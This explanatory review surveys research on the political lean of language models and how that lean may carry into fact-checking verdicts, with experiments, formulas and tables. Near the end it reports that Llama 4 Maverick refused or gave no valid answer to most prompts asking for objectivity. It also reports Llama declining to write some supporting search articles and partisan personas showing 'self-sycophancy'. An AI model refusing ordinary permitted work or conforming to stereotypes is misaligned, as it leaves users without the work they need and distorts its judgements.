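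Older models varied a little more in their politics. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), which also trained models on partisan text, found them in all four quadrants of the Political Compass. It suggests that newer models lean more liberal partly because they were trained on web pages, which tend to be more liberal than older books.

### Base models and tuned models

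In questionnaire tests by Faulborn and colleagues, base models scored near the centre and tuned models scored on the left. This difference may not show how much of the lean comes from tuning, because base models often answer questions incoherently, and random answers also produce a score near the centre.

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, therefore added three measures that don't require a model to answer a quiz. One counts two-word phrases that one party in the US Congress uses much more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. The base models wrote slightly more like Democrats, and the tuned models much more so. The other two measures, based on the models' policy recommendations and texts about politicians, also showed a mild left lean before tuning and a clear one after it. Rozado cautions that incoherent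 writing could make the measures less precise for base models, and that Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English.

A base model's average can also hide strong positions on both sides. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". It seems to have adopted whichever voice the opening suggested. The tuned version answered both openings with a neutral overview.

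Tam also looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. Scores along this pattern span a range of 1.75 in the base model and only 0.40 in the tuned one. Tam derived the pattern from the tuned model, so the base model's scores can't be read directly as left or right. The pattern is still detectable after tuning, and Tam concludes that tuning suppresses partisan writing without removing the underlying knowledge.

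Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forcing such a model to choose. The free-form tests in which models gave only left-wing arguments count against this as a general explanation. But tuning does make neutral answers more common. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a test based on politicians' social media posts, tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3 to 22 per cent in a Gemma model, from 0 to 11 in a Llama model and from 5 to 16 in a Qwen model.

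OLMo 3 is the best model family for tracing a lean through training because its developer published the data and the intermediate versions. Ceron and colleagues found that the base model already took the same side as the tuned versions on the eight issues, though less firmly. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing lean, at least in this family.

### Preference tuning and its raters

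To isolate the raters' influence, researchers could ask left-wing and right-wing people to rate the same replies, then train one copy of a model on each set of ratings. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came close to this, with survey answers in place of ratings. They took 200 US poll questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers, reworded some of them for training and kept the rest for testing. They then trained three base models on eleven mixtures, from all Republican answers to all Democratic ones, and computed

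agreement = n(D) / (n(D) + n(R))

where n(D) and n(R) count a model's answers that match the Democratic and the Republican majority.

All three models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. For instance, when most of the training answers were Democratic, the models' answers were Democratic even more often. On questions left out of the training, their answers shifted in the same direction, but less. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, though their answers still leaned towards the majority side.

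A small majority in the tuning data can therefore become a larger majority in the model's answers. Whether this happened in commercial chatbots is uncertain. The experiment used only opinions that divide the parties as training examples, whereas fewer than 3 per cent of the documents in OLMo 3's instruction-tuning set are political.

A lean can also survive later attempts to remove it. Liu and colleagues further trained partisan versions of Llama 3.1 8B on balanced data. Instruction tuning removed the existing preference, but direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, left it almost unchanged. Smaller models trained on a partisan model's outputs also acquired its preferences, even when those outputs contained no opinion questions. Developers who train models on text from existing chatbots may pass on a lean in this way.

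Reward models reflect the base models they are built on as well as their raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model ranked versions of "Love" highest. A Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, preferred "Freedom". The underlying base models differed in the same way. Love and freedom don't map onto left and right, but the result means a lean in a reward model needn't come from the people who supplied the ratings.

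### Developers, countries and rules

If developers' choices matter, companies that train on similar text should still produce different models. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then judged in a new conversation how favourable each of its descriptions was.

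Western models were relatively positive about figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights, and models from Arab countries were less positive. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians higher than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did, while the Chinese models rated Soviet and Chinese leaders higher. But the language of the prompt had much the same effect as the developer's region. Developers may also train on more text in their local language, so these differences can't be attributed to rules alone.

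A comparison of American models in English avoids part of this problem. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures than xAI's Grok, which was relatively positive about figures associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. That fits xAI's wish to offer an "anti-woke" model. But the OpenAI and Anthropic models resembled Grok, and neither company advertises its models as anti-woke. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify the causes.

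Meta has said that leading models "historically have leaned left" and that it wanted to remove this bias from Llama (quoted in Hagendorff, 2025, *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*). Llama 4 Maverick still leaned left in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests. Grok and Gab's Arya also leaned left in the Washington Post's tests, despite their owners' aims. Grok's answers on Swedish migration policy suggest that developers can shift a model's political positions, but stating a political aim hasn't been enough to remove the default lean.

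### Training on true and false statements

Training on ordinary preference data rewards several things, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truth. Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT wanted to know whether rewarding truth alone could produce a left lean. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, they had GPT-3.5 write TwinViews-13k, a dataset of 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. In one pair, the left statement says that clean energy will create jobs and the right one says that subsidies for it waste taxpayers' money.

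They first tested three existing reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 13 billion parameters. For each, they computed

gap = (mean score of left statements − mean score of right statements) / pooled standard deviation

All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher, and the gap was wider in the larger models. The models also differed in their data and training methods, so size may not be the reason.

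Other measurements of reward models don't show such a clear lean. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models, including two that Fulay and colleagues had tested, with Americans' answers to opinion polls. The models came closest to people from the South with little formal education, who are not the most left-wing group in the country. The methods may explain some of the difference. Elle turned a model's scores for all the answers to a question into a distribution, so a model with only weak preferences would look most like a group whose members disagree.

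Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models on pairs of true and false statements. In the usual method, if a model gives the true statement the score r(T) and the false one r(F), its probability of preferring the truth is

P = exp(r(T)) / (exp(r(T)) + exp(r(F)))

and training adjusts the scores to raise P. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73 per cent.

The researchers started from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size separately on four datasets: science questions (SciQ), facts from Wikipedia (FEVER), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They repeated the training five times with different splits of the data, then scored the political statements.

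Left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. If each combination were a coin toss, at least 11 would lean left only about 0.3 per cent of the time, but the combinations aren't independent because they share base models and political statements. The larger models usually leaned further left.

The lean varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues report a regression with one coefficient for the general preference and one for each topic's departure from it. The table adds the two for each topic, and a positive sum means that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two sets of reward models use different scales, so only figures within a column are comparable.

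| Topic | Existing reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Healthcare | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |

Both sets of models scored right-wing statements higher on taxation, though the truth-trained models' preference was close to zero. The truth-trained models also favoured right-wing statements on the death penalty. Their largest preference for left-wing statements was on labour unions.

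### Two explanations that Fulay and colleagues checked

Political content in the training data could have caused the lean. Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets for such content with a list of keywords, checked the matches by hand, and removed the political examples before the training described above. These made up about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of each of the other datasets, including 35 SciQ examples on climate change. A second search with GPT-3.5, on 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found very little.

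This makes open political content an unlikely cause, but data can shift a model's politics without mentioning politics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports the effect of training GPT-4.1 on 100 conversations about music that favoured country music. On prompts that invited hard-right views, a judge model's average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had apparently linked a taste in music with the politics of people who share it. Models might similarly link true statements in a textbook style with the politics of people who write that way.

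Style could also explain the lean. If false statements and right-wing statements both contained more words like "not", a model could score both lower for that reason. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, it leaned the same way as the reward models, so style may well explain the results on that dataset. On the other three datasets, there was no clear relationship. However, a classifier this simple can't detect subtler features, such as tone or confidence, that a language model can.

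The political statements themselves might favour the left. GPT-3.5, which leaned clearly left in questionnaire tests, wrote them. Another model gave the left-wing statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but gave the right-wing statements an average probability of only 0.65 of being conservative. Some of the right-wing statements use a left-wing style, such as one that defends school choice as a matter of families' "values and preferences".

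The lean may also come from Pythia, since reward models can inherit values from their base models. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which had the largest surplus of left-leaning documents among the pre-training sets that Ceron and colleagues examined. Fulay and colleagues could test this by swapping the labels, so that the same Pythia models learn to reward false statements. If those models still preferred left-leaning statements, training them to reward truth would not be the cause.

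The experiment also tested only small reward models, and no one appears to have repeated it on larger ones. It supports the conclusion that a reward model can lean left after training on apparently non-political facts, but it does not establish that the facts caused the lean.

### Is a left lean inevitable?

Hagendorff thinks a left lean follows from what developers are trying to achieve. The argument has five steps:

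1. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. In practice, being harmless means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion. These aims reflect care and fairness, which liberals emphasise, and leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives also value.
3. Being honest means following the best evidence and expert consensus. People on the far right more often reject that consensus, for example on climate change and vaccines.
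4. A harmless and honest model will therefore side with the left.
5. Researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against harmlessness and honesty.

Hagendorff supports the second step with research on governments. Left-led governments tend to have lower inequality and military spending, and American states with liberal policies tend to have better public health. On this view, it makes sense for a model trained to prevent harm to prefer left-wing policies.

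These correlations among voters and governments can't establish Hagendorff's conclusion that aligned models "must necessarily" lean left. Deciding most economic questions on the basis of harm also requires a political judgement. Supporters of a wealth tax think it prevents harm, while opponents think it does harm by discouraging investment, and an instruction to be harmless doesn't settle which of them is right.

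The order of events in OLMo 3's training raises another difficulty. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter version at each stage. The model's preference for harmless options stayed flat through instruction tuning and jumped when DPO began. A sister model whose DPO data ranked reasoning instead of conduct never acquired the preference. Yet Ceron and colleagues found left-leaning positions in the 7-billion-parameter base model, before either kind of tuning. The models differ in size, so the comparison is imperfect, but in OLMo 3 the lean seems to have come before the preference for harmless options. Hagendorff, by contrast, says the lean seems to enter during tuning and not from the training text.

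Step 2 also separates the two sides' values more sharply than reward models do. Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based reward models rank words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones do, while Gemma-based models rank words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Each family therefore combines values that Hagendorff assigns to opposite sides.

Several models don't lean left in the way the argument predicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always gave both sides when the Washington Post questioned it, and Grok 4 came out right of centre on economics in two questionnaires. Hagendorff could reply that these models are less well aligned, but if alignment is defined to include leaning left, the claim that aligned models inevitably lean left is true only by definition. A model can also be balanced without being indifferent to harm, contrary to what Hagendorff suggests. It can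 explain both sides of a tax debate and still refuse to write racist abuse.

The argument explains models' views on social issues much more convincingly than their support for higher taxes or public health insurance. All 26 models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested, including Grok, were culturally progressive, and rules against discrimination could easily push a model in that direction.

### Accuracy or skewed sources?

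Some questions in political tests depend on facts. One SciQ example asks for the main cause of recent global warming, and the correct answer is human actions. If one party's voters reject that answer more often, an accurate model will agree more with the other party. Accuracy might also affect policy answers, since the serious danger of warming is a reason to favour cleaner energy. On this account, part of the measured left lean is knowledge, and removing that part would make models worse at judging facts.

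People who distrust the sources can accept all of this about the climate. They argue that a model learns from left-leaning documents which claims are well supported, and has no independent way to check them. For example, if journalists and academics wrote more about the harm done by low wages than about jobs lost to minimum wages, each article could be accurate and the overall picture still misleading. The model might then be as confident about the effects of minimum wages, which experts dispute, as about the causes of warming, on which they largely agree.

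The truth-trained reward models should be the best evidence for the accuracy account, and Hagendorff cites them in its support, suggesting that they lean left because they respect the scientific consensus on climate and public health. The results by topic don't fit this well. The lean on climate change was only slightly larger than the general lean, and on healthcare it disappeared. It was largest on labour unions, where many of the disagreements are about values. A general surplus of left-leaning text doesn't explain the results on taxation and the death penalty either, since it should have pushed them to the left as well.

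Skewed sources and accuracy probably both contribute to the lean, in proportions that vary by topic. Opinion questions can't separate the two causes, because a model's support for a policy may reflect values, factual assumptions or both. If the fact-checkers' labels are fair, a model's verdicts on checkable claims can separate them, because skewed sources, unlike accuracy alone, should lead to more mistakes against the right than against the left.

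## Fact-checking by models that were given a political leaning

Researchers can test whether a model's political leaning affects its verdicts by making left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the model and having both check the same claims. If the wording, speaker and evidence also stay the same, any consistent difference between the two sets of verdicts must come from what the researchers did to the model.

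A difference in labels isn't necessarily carry-over, because one version may simply have become stricter with every claim, or worse at the task. Carry-over predicts that each version is harder on the other side's claims. If d is the share of claims that a version marks false, then

carry-over = ½ × [d(left version, right-wing claims) − d(right version, right-wing claims) + d(right version, left-wing claims) − d(left version, left-wing claims)]

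Suppose the left version marks 60 per cent of right-wing claims and 50 per cent of left-wing claims false, while the right version marks 52 and 56 per cent false. The left version is 8 points stricter with right-wing claims and the right version is 6 points stricter with left-wing claims, so carry-over, the average of the two, is 7 points. If the right version were instead 10 points stricter than the left version with both sides' claims, the differences would cancel out and carry-over would be zero. Overall accuracy can't replace this calculation, because it can stay the same when a model makes more errors on one side's claims and fewer on the other's.

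### Training on partisan news and Reddit posts

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, by Shangbin Feng and three colleagues, describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers used RoBERTa, a small 2019 model that fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation. They collected articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets and posts from left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit forums, filtered out hateful text, and further trained a separate copy of RoBERTa on each of the four collections.

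Most copies' scores on the Political Compass changed little. The main exception was the copy trained on left-leaning Reddit posts, whose social score went from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian).

Feng and colleagues next tuned the original model and the four copies to detect misinformation, using 20,690 texts from the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and tested all five on another 5,911. The copies differed only in the partisan text they had been trained on. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on true texts and its accuracy on false texts.

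| Further training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original RoBERTa) | 88.8% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.6% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.8% |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0% |

The copies trained on right-leaning text did slightly worse overall. This could be due to the quality of that text, or to a slant in PolitiFact's labels that made them easier to match after training on left-leaning text.

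The results by source look more like the political leaning carried over into fact-checking. The left-trained copies were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and missed more of it from left-leaning sources such as CNN and the New York Times. The right-trained copies showed the opposite pattern. In one example, both right-trained copies accepted a false text about Donald Trump's claim of record crime, while the left-trained copies rejected it. Only the left-trained copies accepted a false text quoting Bernie Sanders on water prices in Flint.

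The figures for single outlets may be based on very few texts. The copy trained on left-leaning news scored 96.30 per cent on National Review and 82.35 per cent on the Washington Times, which would match 26 correct answers out of 27 and 14 out of 17. If the samples were that small, one text would change a score by 4 to 6 points.

Training on partisan text also changes a model's knowledge along with its leaning, and it is impossible to tell from the verdicts which of the two affected them. A copy trained on a lot of right-leaning news may accept claims that those outlets repeat as fact because the claims appeared often in its training text.

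RoBERTa was also used differently from a chatbot. It learned from labelled examples what a false text looks like, and had no evidence to consult. The Trump text includes a writer's comment that he was "seizing upon increases in isolated cases", so a model could classify it by the tone of the write-up without any information about crime rates. Today's chatbots have learned from far more text, go through preference tuning and can often search the web. The experiment is good evidence that a political leaning can carry over into fact-checking, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in a current chatbot.

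### Telling a model to take a side

Researchers can give a chatbot a leaning with much less work by describing a political persona in the prompt. Some studies that do this look for motivated reasoning, the human habit of judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one already wants. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Dash and colleagues as evidence that models given traits such as a political affiliation show a similar habit.

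Pate and colleagues gave ten models the materials from four experiments in which people had shown motivated reasoning. In one of these, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. None of the models closely reproduced the human pattern, although only three answered often enough to be included in all four comparisons. The researchers also gave some of the models demographic personas for a study of fracking and carbon nanotubes, but those models didn't reproduce the human pattern either.

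These tests covered support for policies and the strength of arguments, so they don't contradict a finding about fact-checking verdicts. But they suggest that describing a person to a model doesn't reliably make it process information as that person would.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) offers a reason. It examined whether models with partisan personas revise their beliefs as people do when they receive new information. The same persona failed in opposite ways depending on whether the question concerned its own party or the other. The paper calls this "self-sycophancy", meaning that the model conforms to its own stereotype of a partisan instead of reasoning from the information provided.

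That makes a persona's wrong verdicts hard to interpret. If a model told to be a conservative accepts a false headline favorable to conservatives, it may have misjudged the headline, or it may have judged it correctly and then given the answer it expects from a conservative.

### Left-wing and right-wing fact-checkers

Prompting a model to be a fact-checker with a political slant leaves less room for this confusion, because the task is still to find out what is true. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built two such bots from GPT-5.1, one prompted to reflect a left-leaning ideology and the other a right-leaning one. Each could search only news sites from its own side and, where possible, fact-checking sites such as Snopes. Each had to begin its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable".

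The bots checked 132 recent headlines, 66 true and 66 false. Half of each set was good for Democrats and half was good for Republicans, according to ratings from a separate group of Americans. In two studies, 705 participants questioned the bots about these headlines. The table shows the range of accuracy across the studies.

| | Left-wing bot | Right-wing bot |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines labelled false | 90–91% | 85–91% |
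| True headlines labelled true | 88–91% | 80–86% |

Both bots were right most of the time, despite a slanted prompt and one-sided news sources. The right-wing bot was somewhat less accurate, mainly on true headlines. He and colleagues changed the persona and the permitted sources together, so the sources alone may explain the gap. For example, right-leaning sites might have covered fewer of the true stories.

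These figures can't rule out carry-over, because they combine headlines that help either party. A bot that wrongly labels 6 of the 66 false headlines is 91 per cent accurate. It might have missed three that favour each side, but if all six favour its own side, it would have missed 18 per cent of the false headlines that do so.

The test was also easier than many real cases. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the bots were supposed to consult such sites, so a search could often find a published fact-check of the headline. When a bot mislabeled a true headline, participants' trust in it fell by about one point on a five-point scale, so even a modest difference in accuracy would matter to readers.

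### Personas in neighbouring tasks

Researchers have also tested political personas on content moderation and sentiment classification, which, like fact-checking, require a model to label texts. These studies show that a persona can change a model's labels without much effect on its overall score, though they don't measure judgements of truth.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six models answer the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented people, then had the models detect harmful content using the most politically extreme of these personas. Overall accuracy hardly changed. But personas with different politics differed in how readily they called something harmful, and on a politically targeted task they tended to defend their own side. Personas with the same politics also agreed with each other more closely in larger models,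 so a more capable model isn't necessarily less partisan.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that personas had much less effect on hate-speech detection than on the questionnaire. In a second task, models classified texts as positive or negative about 30 topics. All the ideological personas reduced accuracy, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, while a centrist persona reduced it by about 3. The reductions were similar for left-wing (10 points) and right-wing (11 points) personas. Playing almost any strong political role causes this loss, so researchers who compared only a left-wing persona with the unprompted model might wrongly attribute it to left-wing politics.

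### Slanting one step of a fact-checking system

An automated fact-checker usually works in several steps, and a slant might enter at any of them. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) deliberately introduced a slant for or against each claim, regardless of its politics, at the start of a system called HerO. Their experiment therefore tests how an early slant affects later steps, not whether the system favors the left or the right.

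HerO first has a language model write short imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim. It uses these articles as search queries to retrieve evidence from a stored collection, because invented articles tend to share vocabulary with real ones. It then writes questions that the evidence answers and bases its verdict on those questions and answers. Bakke and Heggelund used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for each step that needs a language model. They ran the system on 500 claims, both in its normal form and with instructions to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or treated it evenly.

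To compare the retrieved evidence, they used the Jaccard similarity, the number of documents in both lists divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity (J) was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting versions and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones. The paper describes this as about half of the documents being unique to each version, but that is a share of the two lists combined. If both lists have n documents and share s of them, then J = s / (2n − s), so a J of 0.42 means that even the two opposed versions had about 59 per cent of their documents in common.

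The verdicts changed much less. The table shows the normal system's labels and the change in percentage points under each instruction.

| Verdict | Normal system | Supporting articles | Refuting articles | Balanced articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 28.4% | +4.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Refuted | 66.8% | −4.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Not enough evidence | 2.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Conflicting evidence | 2.4% | 0.0 | +0.8 | −0.6 |

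The largest change, 4 points, equals 20 of the 500 claims. These are net changes, so more verdicts may have switched and cancelled each other out. The system gave three different verdicts on a false claim that the Republican politician Matt Gaetz was part of a company that had to pay for hospice fraud. It answered "refuted" with the refuting and balanced articles, "conflicting evidence" with the supporting ones, and "not enough evidence" in its normal form.

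The system's score on a measure that covers both evidence and verdicts fell from 0.518 to 0.48 with supporting articles and to 0.49 with refuting ones. The slant may therefore have worsened the system's performance somewhat in a way that the totals in the table don't show.

### Why the verdicts barely moved

The system uses the slanted article only as a search query, so the slant can affect the verdict only by changing which documents are retrieved. A query written in support of a false claim can still retrieve a document that refutes the claim, since both discuss the same people and events. If the decisive document is retrieved every time, differences among the lower-ranked documents may not affect the verdict. In the Gaetz example, two of the top three pieces of evidence were the same in all four versions. Bakke and Heggelund also suggest that different documents may have contained much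 the same information.

Retrieved documents affected the verdicts far more than the political leaning did. Without them, Llama answered "not enough evidence" for 47 per cent of the claims, compared with 2.4 per cent in the full system. Its verdicts matched the full system's on only 31 per cent of the claims.

Llama refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, but refused to write a refuting article for only 2. Bakke and Heggelund see this as a built-in bias against claims, since "I can't assist with that request" is a useless search query. The damage was limited because the system wrote eight articles per claim, and the 214 refusals removed a little over two of the eight, on average, for each affected claim.

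The developer may have intended the model to refuse to argue for dangerous falsehoods. It would be a political problem if the model refused more often to argue for true or disputed claims from one side, but this experiment didn't test that.

A system can tolerate a slant in this way only if later steps correct for it. If the same model also chooses which documents to trust and writes the verdict, a leaning could affect every step. If the collection of evidence were one-sided, the system would have nothing to correct the slant with. He and colleagues came closer to that situation by slanting both the instructions and the news sources, but their bots still had access to the fact-checking sites.

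### From an imposed leaning to a default one

These experiments can show that a political leaning can change a model's verdicts, and in which direction. It is harder to tell from them how much a model's ordinary left lean changes its verdicts, partly because the imposed leanings are often extreme. *Navigating the digital spectrum* gives one Gemma 3 model's economic coordinate as −2.73 by default, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. Suppose that switching between the two personas shifted the model's verdicts by 7 points. If the effect were proportional to the distance between them, the model's default distance from zero would explain only about 1.3 points. Nobody has shown that the effect is proportional, and zero on that scale isn't a neutral position.

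A persona may also fail to give a model the intended leaning. Models told to be authoritarian and left-wing gave left-wing answers to about three quarters of the economic statements, but authoritarian answers to only 48 per cent of the social ones, which is no better than chance.

Even if giving a model a political persona doesn't change its verdicts, its default leaning could still affect them, because training can affect a model more deeply than a prompt. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* trained GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions, either left-leaning or right-leaning. The model's answers then shifted in the same direction on unrelated topics such as criminal justice. Putting five of the training examples in a prompt produced most of the shift on economics, but much less on other topics. The trained models' scores on a maths test stayed within one point of the original's,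 so a general test of ability wouldn't reveal the change.

Another of the paper's results is closer to fact-checking, though it doesn't involve political leaning. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety advice written in the style of a wellness magazine, and its score for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on accurate answers can therefore make a model more accepting of false beliefs.

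A more direct test would be to remove the default leaning and see whether the verdicts change, but a prompt doesn't seem able to remove it. When *Navigating the digital spectrum* told the largest Gemma 3 model to be a centrist, the model chose the strongest options on 21 per cent of economic statements, down from 61 per cent, but it still leaned left on 64 per cent, down from 71 per cent.

A better experiment would train two copies of a current chatbot on opposite political opinions that contain as few factual claims as possible. The copies and the original would label equal numbers of true and false claims from each side, with and without evidence. The experiment needs the original because comparing only the copies can show that a leaning affects the labels, but not which side, if any, the original treats unfairly.

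## Same facts, different wording or speaker

Researchers can test a model without giving it a political leaning by comparing its verdicts on minimal pairs, which are two versions of a claim that differ only in a loaded word or the speaker's name. Because both versions state the same fact, they are either both true or both false. If a model accepts one and rejects the other, one of its verdicts must be wrong. Researchers can detect this without knowing whether the claim is true, so they don't need fact-checkers' labels, which may themselves be slanted. But the test can't show which verdict was wrong, and a model that gets both versions wrong passes it.

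Suppose each pair has a left-sounding and a right-sounding version. Then

inconsistency = (a + b) / n

slant = (a − b) / n

where n is the number of pairs, a counts those in which the model accepts only the left-sounding version, and b counts those in which it accepts only the right-sounding one. If a is 12 and b is 9 out of 100 pairs, the model is inconsistent on 21 per cent of them, but its slant is only 3 points to the left. Only the slant is evidence of carry-over. Some inconsistency is just noise, because models can change their answer when they get the identical prompt twice.

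### Building the German word pairs

Jakob and colleagues used this method to test fact-checking in German, with a dataset called PolBiX. German suits this because its compound nouns can combine a description and a judgement in one word. The researchers collected 126 euphemisms and dysphemisms from theses, articles and Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o mini generate 450 more word pairs.

They then found 3,677 real-world claims that contained one of the words. The false claims came from fact-checkers and from tweets labelled as fake news. Nearly all the true ones came from four news outlets that survey respondents considered unbiased and high-quality, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung and Der Tagesspiegel. The researchers swapped the word in each claim for its partner and had an OpenAI model correct the grammar.

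One person judged whether each altered claim still stated the same fact, and a second person reviewed the claims the first had accepted. They rejected a swap if one word named a subcategory of the other. For example, "Hartz IV" is one form of "Sozialhilfe" (social assistance), so replacing one with the other changes the claim. They also rejected swaps inside direct quotations and official titles. This left 930 pairs, 577 based on true claims and 353 on false ones.

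Five annotators then decided whether the new word made a claim sound more left-wing or right-wing. On economic topics, they counted redistribution as left and free markets as right. On social topics, they counted personal freedom as left and order or tradition as right. They also marked a word as judgmental if the word itself expressed approval or disapproval, such as "Dreckschleudern" (dirt slingers) for coal power plants. The majority decided each label.

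The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.22 for political direction and 0.50 for whether the new word was judgmental. Unreliable labels make a real effect look smaller, so the test was better at detecting a reaction to judgmental words than to political direction. All five annotators scored as libertarian on the Political Compass, and most scored as economically left.

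### One pair worked through

"Sozialabgaben" are the social insurance contributions that German workers and employers pay. One of the replacements is "Zwangsabgaben" (compulsory levies), which the annotators labelled as economically right-wing and judgmental. In an invented claim, the two versions would be:

- Die Sozialabgaben sind im vergangenen Jahr gestiegen. (Social contributions rose last year.)
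- Die Zwangsabgaben sind im vergangenen Jahr gestiegen. (Compulsory levies rose last year.)

Suppose a model answers "true" in all three runs with the original word, but in only one of three with the replacement. Its average verdict falls from 1 to 0.33. The drop might come from the replacement's politics or from its harsh tone, and one pair of wordings isn't enough to tell which.

The dataset also replaces "Sozialabgaben" with "Beitragspflichten" (obligations to contribute), which the annotators labelled as right-wing but not judgmental. If the model still accepts the claim with this word, the drop is more likely due to the judgmental tone than to the political slant. In that case, a left-wing insult, such as "Blutgeschäfte" (blood deals) for arms exports, should also lower a verdict.

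Jakob and colleagues separated the two influences with a logistic regression across all the pairs. In simplified notation, it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂V + b₃J₀ + b₄J₁ + b₅R

Here p is the probability that the model accepts the altered claim, T is the truth label of the original and V is the model's average verdict on the original. J₀ and J₁ record whether the original word and its replacement are judgmental. R is the political direction of the change, with right as positive. Because the equation includes V, b₄ and b₅ measure the effect of the new word after accounting for the model's verdict on the original claim. A negative b₅ means the model favours left-wing wording.

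### What moved the verdicts

Six models judged each claim three times. A simple prompt required a "true" or "false" answer. A second prompt added the sentence "Evaluate objectively and independently of opinions or political interpretation."

The table converts the regression's coefficients into multipliers of the odds that a model accepts a claim. A multiplier of 1 means no effect. In the last two columns, a number below 1 means the model favours left-wing wording.

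| Model | Judgmental word, simple prompt | Judgmental word, objective prompt | Right-wing shift, simple prompt | Right-wing shift, objective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| o4-mini | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | – | 0.76 | – |

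For example, if GPT-4o mini would otherwise have a 60 per cent chance of accepting a claim, the odds are 1.5. A judgmental word multiplies those odds by 0.42, which lowers the chance to 39 per cent. A shift to the right without a judgmental word lowers it from 60 to only 58 per cent.

All the effects of judgmental words in the table are statistically significant. The only significant effects of political direction are the two Llama models' preferences for left-wing wording under the simple prompt. Separate analyses of economic and social claims found a few more effects, but they didn't all favour the same side. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured left-wing wording on social topics under the simple prompt and right-wing wording on economic topics under the objective prompt.

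Asking the models to be objective didn't remove either effect. Judgmental words still lowered the verdicts of every model that could be tested, and Llama 3.3 went from favouring left-wing wording overall to favouring right-wing wording on economic claims. Llama 4 Maverick failed to give a valid answer to 92 per cent of the prompts that asked for objectivity, so the researchers left those results out. They think its refusals may be a sign of caution, but refusing so often also makes it less useful for fact-checking.

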